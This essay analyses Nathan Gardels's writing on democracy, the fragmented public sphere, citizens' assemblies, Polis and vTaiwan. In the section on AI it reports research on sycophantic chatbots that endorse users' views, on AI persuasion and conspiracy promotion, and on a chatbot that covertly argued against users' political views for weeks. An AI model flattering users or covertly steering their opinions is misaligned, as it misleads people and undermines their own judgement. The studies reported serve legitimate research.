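# Nathan Gardels on AI, Democracy and the Public Sphere

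## Who Gardels is and what he proposed before generative AI

Nathan Gardels is a journalist and editor who writes about how democracies govern themselves. He edited *New Perspectives Quarterly*, a journal of social and political thought, from 1985 to 2014, according to the Democracy & Culture Foundation. In 2010 he and the billionaire investor Nicolas Berggruen founded the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. He is now a senior adviser to the institute and editor-in-chief of its magazine, *Noema*. In much of his writing there, he argues that democracy needs a shared space in which citizens can hear and test each other's claims. He argues that digital media have broken up that space, and that artificial intelligence may worsen the damage or help repair it. Either way, he thinks repair requires new institutions in which ordinary people deliberate.

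Gardels developed most of these ideas between roughly 2010 and 2020, before generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. For much of that decade, he envisioned institutions full of eminent people.

He also helps build some of the projects he reports on. The Berggruen Institute's *Think Long California* lists him on the team behind a committee that got part of California's ballot law rewritten, and its *Shaping the Future of Governance Through Digital Democracy* lists him again for Engaged California, the state's programme for online public deliberation. He is open about the connection, but he has a stake in the successes he reports.

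His *Noema* editorials need care for a different reason. He typically states a thesis, quotes a contributor at length, and ends with a prediction, so readers can mistake the contributor's views for his. *Another Kind Of Democratic Future*, for example, opens with a quotation from the Berggruen Institute's *Renewing Democracy in the Digital Age* (2020), a report Gardels co-chaired, and then gives most of its space to Claudia Chwalisz, an advocate of assemblies of randomly selected citizens. Chwalisz can imagine such assemblies acquiring binding powers and perhaps replacing elected bodies altogether, and Gardels quotes her with approval. In his own sentences, he predicts only that these practices will become as integral to liberal democracy as elections are. He has made that prediction more than once in nearly the same words, so it can safely be attributed to him.

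### The vocabulary

The *public sphere* is the shared space in which citizens see and test competing claims before a society decides. Gardels and his colleagues often call it the public square. *Deliberative democracy* is the view that public decisions should rest on informed, reasoned exchange among citizens as well as on votes. Deliberation gives citizens a chance to change the preferences that a vote would otherwise simply record.

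*Sortition* means choosing participants by lot, as courts do with jurors, usually with some adjustment so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. A *citizens' assembly* is a group chosen this way that hears evidence, deliberates over several sessions and makes recommendations.

Gardels's own favourite term, *mediating institution*, is the loosest of these. He uses it for a non-partisan body that stands between the public and government and helps turn many views into workable agreement. The term defines the body's function but not its membership, and Gardels has proposed both a panel of retired judges and a group of a hundred people picked by lottery.

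### The citizens' council that had few ordinary citizens

California lets people write a law, gather signatures for it and put it straight to a statewide vote. By 2010 many Californians blamed this system, along with a gridlocked legislature and a volatile tax base, for the state's recurring budget crises. Berggruen put up $20 million and convened the Think Long Committee for California to propose reforms. The committee published *A Blueprint to Renew California* in November 2011. Its members included former US secretaries of state Condoleezza Rice and George Shultz, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, former governor Gray Davis and former state chief justice Ronald George. Gardels is not listed as a member, but Berggruen thanks him in the foreword for many hours of work with the committee and its constituencies, and Gardels has since written of the blueprint as "ours".

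Its most unusual proposal was a Citizens Council for Government Accountability, with thirteen voting members. The governor would appoint nine, the Senate Rules Committee two and the speaker of the Assembly two, for staggered six-year terms with a limit of two terms. The committee wanted "distinguished residents", such as prominent scholars, former governors, judges, university presidents, leaders from industry and labour, and young entrepreneurs. The council could issue subpoenas and have its opinion of other people's initiatives printed on the ballot. It could also put its own initiatives before the voters without collecting signatures, by a simple majority of the council for an ordinary statute and two-thirds for a constitutional amendment. A guaranteed budget of at least $2.5 million a year would stop the governor or legislature from underfunding it.

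The public had a limited role, through hearings, a "social media window" for comments and the final vote. The committee also drew on a deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss balanced material and question experts. But it used the June 2011 poll to diagnose problems (Californians thought the state wasted nearly 40 cents of every dollar) and gave no seats to randomly chosen people.

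The blueprint drew a charge of elitism within weeks. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Elite Council Would Have King-Like Powers* (2011), a column that first ran in the *Sacramento Bee*, pointed out that seven appointees could vote to put a measure on the ballot, while everyone else had to gather hundreds of thousands of signatures. Voters could not remove the appointees, and the Senate could do so only for malfeasance or corruption. The column also predicted that one party would dominate, and the blueprint's appointment rules support this prediction. The governor had to pick at least two members from outside the two big parties, which left seven places for the governor's own party. The Senate and Assembly appointments would add one more each, giving that party nine of the thirteen seats, exactly enough to put a constitutional amendment on the ballot.

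Other critics thought the council too weak to matter. A commentary from the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "toothless", and *Think Long Comes Up Short* (Greenhut, 2012) dismissed it as window dressing for a $10 billion tax increase. On the left, the political blog Calitics had objected from the start to a billionaire paying for "corporate-friendly" reform. But in response to an earlier draft that gave the council 21 members, a commentator for NBC Bay Area saw a case for "an honest bit of elitism", given how poorly the public understood its system of government.

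The committee's partial answer was that its council could only propose, and the voters would still decide. That rebuts the "king-like" charge but not the complaint about the agenda, since choosing what a whole state votes on is itself a considerable power. An opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor defended the committee as an independent group of "high-profile citizens", a description that tends to support the critics' point.

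The council never reached the ballot. The committee had pledged to put it there (California's Capitol, *New "Citizens Council" Would Right California's Wrongs, Group Says*), but in January 2012 the committee turned instead to backing a measure from another reform group, California Forward. Grimes (2012) mocked the move in *Bored CA Billionaire Groups Merge*. By that November, Lake Tahoe News judged in *Reforming California easier said than done* (2012) that the committee's eminent members had not got very far.

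### A theory of insulated government

Meanwhile, the two founders had developed a theory to support the idea. In *Intelligent Governance for the 21st Century*, Berggruen and Gardels (2013) compared China's rule by trained officials with America's "consumer democracy" and concluded that each lacked what the other had. In their view, China needed more participation and accountability, while the United States needed a "more depoliticized democracy", in which part of government would look after the long term, protected from election campaigns and the lobbies that exploit them. They proposed combining "knowledgeable democracy" with "accountable meritocracy". This meant devolving decisions to citizens where citizens are competent to make them, and delegating complicated ones upwards to people whom the public accepts as legitimate.

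The book includes a model constitution. Dennis Shen, who reviewed the book for the London School of Economics, wrote that citizens would elect the lower house indirectly, through a pyramid structure, and that the upper house would be appointed. Shen liked the book and expected this part to start a heated debate, but complained that the authors said little about how anyone might introduce such a system. The complaint is fair, because sitting legislators would have to abolish the elections that put them in office.

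In *Renovating Democracy*, Gardels and Berggruen (2019) argued that democracies must find ways to agree and to plan beyond the next election, or fall behind a rival that can. They told readers who suspected them of sympathizing with Beijing that they were in no way suggesting that the West turn to autocracy.

### What became law in 2014

The committee had one clear success in changing how Californians make laws, a much more modest reform called SB 1253, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in September 2014. In *Initiative Reform is Only the First Step for the Think Long Committee*, Gardels (2014) called it the most significant change to the state's ballot politics in four decades. Once sponsors of an initiative have a quarter of the signatures they need, the state must notify the legislature, which holds hearings at least 131 days before the election. Sponsors can correct mistakes in their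 text, or withdraw the initiative if they and the legislators agree on a bill instead. The law also gives sponsors an extra month to collect signatures and presses the state to show voters who is paying for each campaign.

Gardels traced the proposal to the 2011 blueprint and credited the final version to a coalition that met for a year and a half. Its members included the League of Women Voters, Common Cause, the NAACP, the state Chamber of Commerce and a union of school employees. He admired the coalition as a model of civic engagement, though it was made up of organisations and nobody in it was chosen by lot. In the same article he listed the three pillars of the committee's programme as initiative, budget and tax reform, which no longer included the citizens' council. That November, voters approved a budget reserve of the kind the committee wanted, but the tax reform has never been finished.

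Fox, who had sat in the working group, wrote in *Initiative reform* (2014) that the law was "okay as far as it goes" but wished that it went further. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Brown approves major changes in initiative process* (2014) reported the opposite worry from Joel Anderson, a Republican state senator, that the law would restrict citizens' ability to put measures before voters.

Gardels himself later raised the objection that turned out to matter, which is that a law meant to make room for deliberation also gave well-funded sponsors something to trade. In his chapter of the Berggruen Institute report, he credits the new procedure with California's minimum-wage and digital-privacy laws, which both began as initiatives and ended as negotiated bills. He then describes how soda companies used it in 2018. They qualified an initiative that would have required a two-thirds vote for all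 local taxes and fees, which would have devastated local government finances, and they refused to withdraw it until the legislature agreed to a twelve-year moratorium on local soda taxes. Gardels calls this "extortion".

He proposed two fixes. The first, borrowed from Switzerland, would let the legislature answer a statutory initiative with a rival measure by simple majority instead of the two-thirds now required. The second was a panel of randomly selected voters who would examine each initiative and report to the electorate, as Oregon already did. He wanted the panels because businesses and legislators were bargaining over the public's law without the public. He drew this argument for sortition, which the 2011 blueprint had lacked, from experience with his own reform.

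### Appointees first, then a lottery

By then Gardels had changed his account of the problem the institutions were meant to solve, from short-term politics in the state capital in 2011 to social media in *Renovating Democracy*. He and Berggruen argue in the book that, paradoxically, the more people take part in politics, the greater the need for impartial bodies that can establish facts and broker trade-offs. Their remedy, which they called "participation without populism", was to make referendums and online participation part of the system, with new mediating institutions to slow them down. In his *Weekend Roundup* on the book, Gardels traced this combination to the American Founders' preference for cool deliberation and to Progressive Era reformers, who introduced citizens' initiatives but also delegated authority to "knowledgeable bodies". In the same column he relayed high praise from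 the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who later co-chaired the institute's 2020 report with him.

That report, published in March 2020, contains Gardels's fullest design, which puts appointed experts and ordinary citizens in one chamber. California's elected Senate and Assembly would merge into a single lower house with smaller districts. Local officials, the governor and legislative leaders would appoint members of a new Senate to eight-year terms for their expertise and experience. Citizens drawn by lot would join them in rotation for shorter periods. Gardels gives no proportions, but he says the citizens would "leaven" the body, which suggests they would be a minority. This Senate would give a "second reading" to initiatives and to bills from the lower house, negotiate with sponsors, and draft its own measures. The elected house or the voters would make the final decision.

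The chapter also comes closest to answering the charge of technocracy directly. Gardels, who co-chaired the institute's working group on redesigning institutions with Mario Monti, admires the unelected government that Monti led in Italy from 2011 to 2013. He doubts that any partisan election could have produced its pension cuts, but he names the "chief flaw" of such governments: the public saw Monti's as illegitimate, even though a parliamentary majority had approved it. He proposes that experts draft policy after wide consultation and put the draft before citizens' assemblies. A referendum would then confirm it, so citizens would mainly be consenting to policy that experts still write.

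Gardels also wanted AI built into these procedures wherever it improved consultation or deliberation. This line attracted little notice in early 2020, but he reported that the document "fell onto fertile ground" at its launch in London. California still elects its Senate, though the institute later campaigned for another of the document's proposals, a year of environmental service for young people.

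Within months, Gardels's emphasis shifted toward citizens' assemblies. The March report had predicted that a range of devices, from online lawmaking to second readings, would become as integral to democracy as elections. When Gardels repeated the prediction in *Noema* that July, after a convention of randomly selected citizens in France had delivered its climate proposals, he applied it to "citizens' assemblies and other such deliberative practices". He kept to bodies of that sort in his later editorials. By 2025, in *A New Governing Ecosystem Is Evolving*, he was presenting mediating institutions as a counterweight to the political elites who dominate elections, whereas the counterweight proposed in 2011 was to have been made up of former governors and university presidents.

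Gardels stops mentioning the appointed Senate in these later pieces, though he does not argue against it. His case against elections has changed little. The 2011 council was to have long terms to shield its members from campaigns, and the assemblies he praises in 2025 meet outside "the fever of the electoral arena" and take their facts from experts. Choosing members by lot answers the 2011 complaint that the governor's friends would run California, but voters still cannot remove the members, which was the other complaint. That objection grows stronger as such bodies gain power, and in 2025 Gardels saw it as a limitation that most of them can only advise.

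## How digital media and AI break up the public sphere

Gardels wants new democratic institutions because he thinks the existing ones have lost the public sphere they relied on. He has assembled this diagnosis over several years, mostly from other people's ideas, and explains it most fully in *Approaching The Infopocalypse*. He describes a chain of causes that leads from editors losing power to the rise of strongmen. The evidence is much better for some links in this chain than for others.

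### From lost gatekeepers to strongmen

In the age of newspapers and broadcasting, editors decided whose claims reached a large audience. Social networks let anyone publish to anyone. In *Participation At Scale Can Repair The Public Square*, Gardels writes that these networks have "cast out the gatekeepers" and put amateurs on the same level as experts and elected representatives. He does not want the gatekeepers back, because he thinks they edited out voices they did not want to hear. He also thinks nobody could restore them now.

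Gardels draws on Byung-Chul Han, a South Korea-born German philosopher whom he interviewed in *All That Is Solid Melts Into Information*, to explain why more voices did not produce better public debate. Han argues that information only accumulates, whereas a narrative tells people what the facts mean and gives them something in common. In his example, medieval Europeans understood plague through the Christian story of sin. People today get the figures without a story, and some turn to conspiracy theories to supply one. Digital networks make this worse because messages travel from one private space to another, so people receive a great deal without becoming an audience that has heard the same thing. "The web does not create a public," Han says. He calls the result *infocracy*, a regime in which floods of information replace shared public discussion.

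Gardels takes the economics from Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University. In *The New Media Goliaths*, DiResta describes the "media-of-one", a commentator who builds a large following around a single point of view and makes a living from it. Propagandists of the broadcast age had to persuade a whole nation, but a niche propagandist needs only a loyal fraction of it. These commentators use outrage to get attention on social media, then convert some of it into paid subscriptions. Subscribers can afford only a handful of these, so the commentator has to tell them what they want to hear and keep them suspicious of every rival source. Even attacks from outsiders become a reason to subscribe. In January 2023, for instance, the commentator Steven Crowder complained to nearly six million YouTube subscribers that a $50 million offer from a conservative media company was a "slave contract".

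In his summary, Gardels attributes this to social networks that "monetize attention", but he leaves out that DiResta puts more weight on patronage than on advertising. Her model for this kind of propaganda comes from Substack, a newsletter service that had no ads and no ranking algorithm for its newsletters. A reformed feed might make it harder to attract new readers with outrage, but a writer with thousands of paying subscribers would still have good reason to keep them angry.

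In Gardels's account, audiences then settle into separate realities, and no place remains where everyone can hear rival claims debated. He quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned of "an arms race of ploy and counterploy" that destroys the whole notion of objectivity. He also cites Aviv Ovadya, then at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who used the word "infopocalypse" for a failure of the marketplace of ideas so complete that people believe either nothing or lies. Gardels concludes in his own words that democracy cannot survive such a failure, though he credits the insight to Dennett and Han.

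By spring 2024, Gardels was writing that the public square had "virtually disappeared" and that niche propagandists were making compromise impossible. In *Listen up, ruling elites* (2025), the sortition blog Equality by Lot quotes him as saying that polarization "feeds the appeal of authoritarian strongmen", who pose as tribunes of the people and promise to lay down the law.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

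Researchers can test the middle of this chain by altering what people see online and measuring the effect on their politics. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Its 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. A control group kept the platforms' normal ranking. The others got one of five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, pushing down insults, or adding news from credible outlets.

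On average, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the feeds reversed roughly two and a half years of growth. The change on the researchers' broader index of polarization was tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations. The feeds had no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

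Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found even less. Polarization did not change when researchers cut back reshares, demoted like-minded sources or restored chronological feeds. But switching an algorithm off may be a poor test of the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving to the algorithmic feed made people use X more and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. Moving off it did not shift them back. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this was because people kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. One of the researchers told PsyPost that the effects were small, between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations,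 but had appeared after only seven weeks.

So feeds do affect politics, but it is less clear whether they break up the public. X's algorithm pushed its users in one direction and, according to Stray and colleagues, left hostility between the parties unchanged. All these experiments changed what some individuals saw, but not their friends' feeds or the propagandists' income. Stray and colleagues expect the same changes to have a bigger effect if a platform made them for everyone. The studies therefore cannot refute Gardels's claim, which is about the whole system, but they give him little reason to treat feeds as the main cause of polarization.

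The evidence partly supports the link between selling attention and division. Controlled experiments in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found the effect described in the title. But a platform may be able to sell attention without ranking posts this way. Under the less divisive rankings, participants in Stray and colleagues' study spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X (about 20 seconds a day).

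The claim about separate realities is weaker. Stray and colleagues cite growing evidence that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy material on social media. This evidence is compatible with DiResta's picture of devoted niche followings, but hard to reconcile with the claim that the public square has virtually disappeared.

It is also unclear how much of a shared public sphere there was to lose. DiResta recalls that a century ago the journalist Walter Lippmann already doubted that an informed public existed, since people who shared one world could still "think and feel in different ones". His rival John Dewey believed a public did exist, but he too thought it was naturally divided and that the press had to work against this. DiResta calls the decline of the old media filters unambiguously good. Gardels accepts much of this history, but his argument depends on there having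 been a time when citizens did test claims together, and he does not say when that was.

Another objection is that Han, and Gardels after him, blame a technology for what politics did. American polarization has causes much older than social media. After the civil rights laws of the 1960s, conservatives gradually gathered in one party and liberals in the other, so policy disagreements increasingly became disagreements between parties. Han's theory of information doesn't explain that change. But Han doesn't attribute everything to technology. He calls digitalization "another reason" for the crisis, beside the loss of common narratives and rituals. Gardels is even less of a determinist. In *Participation At Scale* he attributes the polarization that comes with social networks to the absence of mediating platforms, which implies that the same networks could have had a different effect. This position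 is more defensible than his slogans suggest, but it makes the diagnosis depend on the remedy, since the main evidence that such platforms were missing would be that adding them helps.

### Is power too widely spread?

Gardels ends *Approaching The Infopocalypse* with his own argument. Republics, he writes, have survived by creating institutions that check concentrated power, and they now need checks for an age when power is "so distributed that the public sphere itself is disempowered". His concern is the opposite of the usual worry that technology companies hold too much power, which would call for breaking them up or regulating them. When power is dispersed, a republic instead needs bodies that bring people back together, and Gardels gives this job to his mediating institutions.

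The argument wrongly equates having a voice with having power. Hundreds of millions of people can now publish, but a few companies decide whose posts spread. The media scholar Nick Couldry argues in an essay for Harvard's Ash Center (2024) that large corporations designed these spaces, control them for profit and keep people in them because everyone else is there. That control can change opinions, as in the X experiment, where one company's ranking moved them in a direction its users had not chosen. DiResta gave her essay its title because the supposed Davids of independent media have become Goliaths, often on good terms with politicians and billionaires.

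During Elon Musk's bid for Twitter, Gardels wrote *The Digital Is Political*, in which he endorsed Jamie Susskind's case for checks on the "unaccountable power" of private technology companies. Susskind's examples include inspections of high-risk platforms, professional duties for the people who run them, and a right of appeal against important algorithmic decisions. Gardels added that networks of peers also need impartial institutions to sort out truth claims and host dialogue between hostile groups. That earlier essay has the better account because in it Gardels supports both kinds of check. A citizens' assembly might give people somewhere to reason together, but it would not change the ranking algorithm.

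### What AI adds

Gardels says little about how AI would do further damage. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* (2026), he says that the present disruption differs from earlier ones in its scale and global reach, "supercharged by generative AI". He also says that models hallucinate and leave information out. The one study he discusses, in a long quotation from the political theorist Hélène Landemore, suggests uniformity more than fragmentation. *The Economist* compared 25 AI models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models tended to compress the world's moral diversity and that their values were often more extreme than the average respondent's.

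If a billion people got their opinions from a few similar models, they would face a problem that Han did not describe, which *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls "manufactured consensus". The paper also gives a reason to expect the opposite, citing a finding that sycophantic chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do. A chatbot that agrees with each user separately would create a private space for each of them. It is too early to say which effect will be stronger.

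More is known about persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader discussed a British policy question by text with a member of the public. The debaters had chosen the questions and did an average of eight hours of paid research, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further.

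The AI won by writing more, about 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had had extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. This is the best evidence for Dennett's fear, because it suggests that a listener alone with a fluent machine is bad at testing what it says.

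The effect fades, however. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It also depends on how the model is set up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

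Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, a normal chatbot, or a normal chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

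The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Kalla's own earlier work relied on such experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperform standard campaign advertisements. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly thinks that attention is much harder to get than agreement. He also notes that tailoring arguments to the individual added little in a study of 42,000 people, which weakens the case that AI will perfect niche propaganda. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of superhuman persuasion outside the laboratory and found none.

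A one-point shift, if it is more than noise, could still matter in a close election. But only someone who controlled a popular chatbot could cause it, and the problem would then be that power is too concentrated.

AI may harm the public sphere more by weakening journalism than by persuading people. Zuckerman (2026), in *Civic Information Architecture*, observes that people are moving from search engines to AI, which worsens the finances of journalism just as large platforms retreat from fact-checking. If newspapers close, fewer people will be paid to find out whether a claim is true. That would support Gardels's general worry better than any of the persuasion experiments do.

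### Do disruptive media tame themselves?

Gardels's 2026 essay is nonetheless optimistic, drawing on Macario Schettino, a Mexican writer on history and politics. In *The Rise & Fall Of Liberal Democracy's Shared Fiction*, Schettino argues that each disruptive medium of the past 500 years was "eventually tamed by the same technology that caused it". Printed pamphlets split Christendom, and printed treatises and encyclopedias later built the Enlightenment. Early newspapers stirred up revolution, but mature ones became daily reading for stable citizens. Dictators used radio and film, but television and regulated journalism later gave the postwar democracies a calmer national conversation. If the pattern holds, Schettino expects AI to shape the next version of social media into something that settles the present disorder.

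Schettino's claim that new media are disruptive is fairly sound. Origins' *Faith, History, and the City of God in the 21st Century* reports a study in which the presence of a printing press before 1500 strongly predicted that a town would turn Protestant. His claim that the disruption is later tamed rests on three cases, two of which are print, and he leaves out the telegraph and the telephone. He also uses a loose standard for what counts as settled. His century of stable "citizen-democracy", from 1815 to 1914, includes the revolutions of 1848 and the American Civil War, and for most of it most European adults could not vote.

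The time that earlier media revolutions took to settle is not encouraging either. Schettino counts 131 years from Luther's theses to the Peace of Westphalia, but counting from Gutenberg's invention of the press around 1440 makes it about two centuries. The Thirty Years' War, which took place in that period, killed roughly a third of the people of Central Europe by Schettino's figure. The mass media took two world wars and a Cold War to settle. Gardels repeats the dates and the wars and concludes mainly that change will not happen overnight.

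It is also doubtful that the medium did the taming. Westphalia was a treaty, television is a different medium from radio, and regulated journalism depends on rules that somebody had to write. *Everything happens so much* summarizes Benedict Anderson's well-known account, in which print created nations through its interaction with capitalism and the diversity of human languages. Schettino's third case also undermines the last step in Gardels's own argument. Hitler and Mussolini rose with a medium that let one voice reach millions, so a shared national audience does not protect against strongmen and may help them.

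Gardels's earlier version of this theory was better. In a 2022 passage reproduced on a Claremont McKenna College blog, he wrote that technological revolutions begin with a liberating breakthrough, provoke a reaction against its abuses, and end when a new governing order keeps the benefits and curbs the excesses. In that version, people have to build the new order, and Gardels only hoped it was on its way. By 2026 he was no longer so cautious. Schettino wrote "if the pattern holds", but Gardels, introducing him, wrote that the same will be true of social media linked to AI.

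## Citizens' assemblies and other bodies meant to repair it

Gardels thinks the tools for repairing the public sphere already exist and governments only have to use them. In *Participation At Scale*, he describes five methods for citizens to deliberate, and argues that all of them can now work online with far more people than would fit in a room. The five methods differ in who takes part and who has to act on the result.

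| Institution | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis | Anyone who creates an account | Post statements and vote on other people's | A map of opinion groups and a ranking of statements | Nobody |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample, often several hundred people | Study balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts | Surveys from before and after, or a ranked list of conclusions | Nobody, unless a law or a promise says so |
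| Policy jury | Thousands of people chosen by lot | Hear the case for and against one policy | A verdict | Legislators, who are expected to heed it but need not |
| Citizens' initiative review | A policy jury for a ballot measure | Judge whether the measure serves the public | Findings in the official voter guide | The voters |
| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Deliberate and draft proposals | Recommendations | In Gardels's design, the voters, in a binding referendum; in practice, usually the government |

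### How Polis ranks statements

Participants on Polis can vote on statements but can't reply to them, which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, says removes much of the motive for trolling. The software groups participants who vote alike and shows them the groups on a map, so anyone who wants a statement to do well has to word it to win votes from other groups.

As Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Structure of Bridging*, Polis first estimates the votes that people have not cast, then reduces the table of votes to two dimensions and looks for clusters of voters. It scores a statement by multiplying together the share of each cluster that agrees with it.

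Suppose that 100 people have split into a group of 70 and a group of 30. One statement wins 63 votes in the large group and 3 in the small one, 66 in all. It scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Another wins 42 votes in the large group and 18 in the small one. That is only 60 in all, but it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ranks far above the first. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the organisation behind Polis, the aim is to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Even one small group can keep a statement down if it is united against it. (Polis also adds one to the agreements and two to the votes before dividing, to steady the scores of statements with few votes. That would barely change the numbers here.)

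Blair and colleagues point out that the rule can, oddly, rank a statement with uneven support above one that both groups support equally. Suppose a third statement also wins 60 votes, 30 from each group. Everyone in the small group agrees with it, but only 43% of the large group does. It scores 1 × 0.43 = 0.43, which beats the statement with 60% support in both groups. Remesh, another deliberation platform, scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group and would put the two in the opposite order.

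They mainly object that Polis relies on a single division of participants into groups, which may miss other important splits. They would treat every statement as dividing the participants into supporters and opponents, and average a statement's score over all these divisions. In their tests, the resulting scores were much more robust to missing votes, and most votes on such platforms are missing. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its own scores can vary a lot with the choice of groups.

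Ranking by agreement also has a political drawback, because the divisive statements that Gardels likes to see "migrate to the margins" may be the ones a government has to decide on. On Join, a Taiwanese government platform that also uses Polis, more than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers, sex offenders and child abusers. They ended up agreeing on ways to prevent the crimes, such as alcohol locks in cars. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) concluded that caning had been the wrong question. That may be right, but the process left unanswered whether the state should cane people. *Computing Consensus* (2026) makes the related criticism that technologists who claim to save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is.

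### The record of vTaiwan

Gardels's main example of Polis in use is vTaiwan, a platform that Taiwanese civic hackers built in 2015. Its best-known success concerned Uber. Participants split into a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group about twice as large, then began posting statements that both groups could support, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance. Almost all participants agreed with seven statements. Some were vague ("The government should set up a fair regulatory regime"), but others were specific enough to use, such as one about letting drivers join several fleets. Tang took the seven statements into talks with Uber and the taxi drivers, and the government adopted rules along the same lines.

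In 2025, Gardels wrote that vTaiwan had "so far" handled 26 national issues and that more than 80% had led to government action. Those figures were about seven years old. In August 2018, MIT Technology Review found 26 cases and 80 percent listed on vTaiwan's website. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, from *Plurality*, a book Tang co-wrote, counts 28 issues, so the total has hardly grown. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create the platform, explained that it "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018", in a remark Noveck quotes in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*

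Government action also doesn't always lead to a law. In 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to settle a dispute over online alcohol sales that had been stuck for about four years, and the government had a draft bill within weeks. A new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one was never reintroduced.

People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that by 2025 vTaiwan had five to seven active volunteers, around 50 participants per event and no direct government support. It still has some influence. The volunteers say Taiwan's human rights commission used some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law, but they have no figures for how many policies they have shaped.

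*Plurality* attributes the decline to the pandemic, the heavy load on volunteers, a narrow focus on technology and the lack of any duty on the government to respond. On Join, by contrast, once a petition passes 5,000 signatures, a participating agency must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal. About half of Taiwan's population has used Join at some point. Join is also simpler, covers more subjects and has government backing, so the duty to reply doesn't fully explain its popularity. But people seem to lose interest when nothing comes of their efforts. Noveck reports that residents of Madrid submitted 28,000 proposals to their city's platform and only one became policy. Sign-ups there have fallen sharply.

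### What deliberation does to partisans

Deliberative polls start from a random sample, so they give a better idea of what the whole public might think after some study than Polis does, which records the views of whoever chooses to take part. Gardels took part in an online deliberative poll on fact-checking social media. The other participants preferred oversight by an independent citizens' body to regulation by companies or government, which is also the kind of answer he would give.

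He relies for evidence on James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who invented the method. Gardels says 30 years of Fishkin's work consistently show that polarization dissipates under structured deliberation. The best-known test is America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed 47 policy proposals in groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same surveys without attending.

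In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized between the parties. On 20 of these, Democrats and Republicans moved significantly closer together compared with the control group. On a 100-degree scale of warmth toward the other party, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose 13.8 degrees more than in the control group, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose 14.9 degrees more. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 10 degrees among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, compared with about 1.5 degrees in the six-month experiment with social media feeds.

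The parties sometimes moved closer because one shifted toward the other's position. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democrats, who already opposed the idea, opposed it more. On other questions, Democrats moved toward Republicans. For example, Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

These are large effects, but the other institutions on Gardels's list won't necessarily produce them. He describes citizens in all such bodies as seeking consensus, which Fishkin's method deliberately avoids. Participants never make a joint decision, and they give their final views in confidential questionnaires so that nobody feels pressure to go along with the group. Fishkin told Democracy Journal that he considers the citizens' assembly a "debilitated version" of his method.

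The changes in policy views did not last either. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again ten months after Dallas for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* The participants had gone much of the way back to their old positions, and the difference from the control group appeared to "wash out". The researchers reply that this hardly matters if the purpose is to advise a government, which needs to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is fair, but the reversal matters a good deal for Gardels's aim of repairing a whole society's public sphere.

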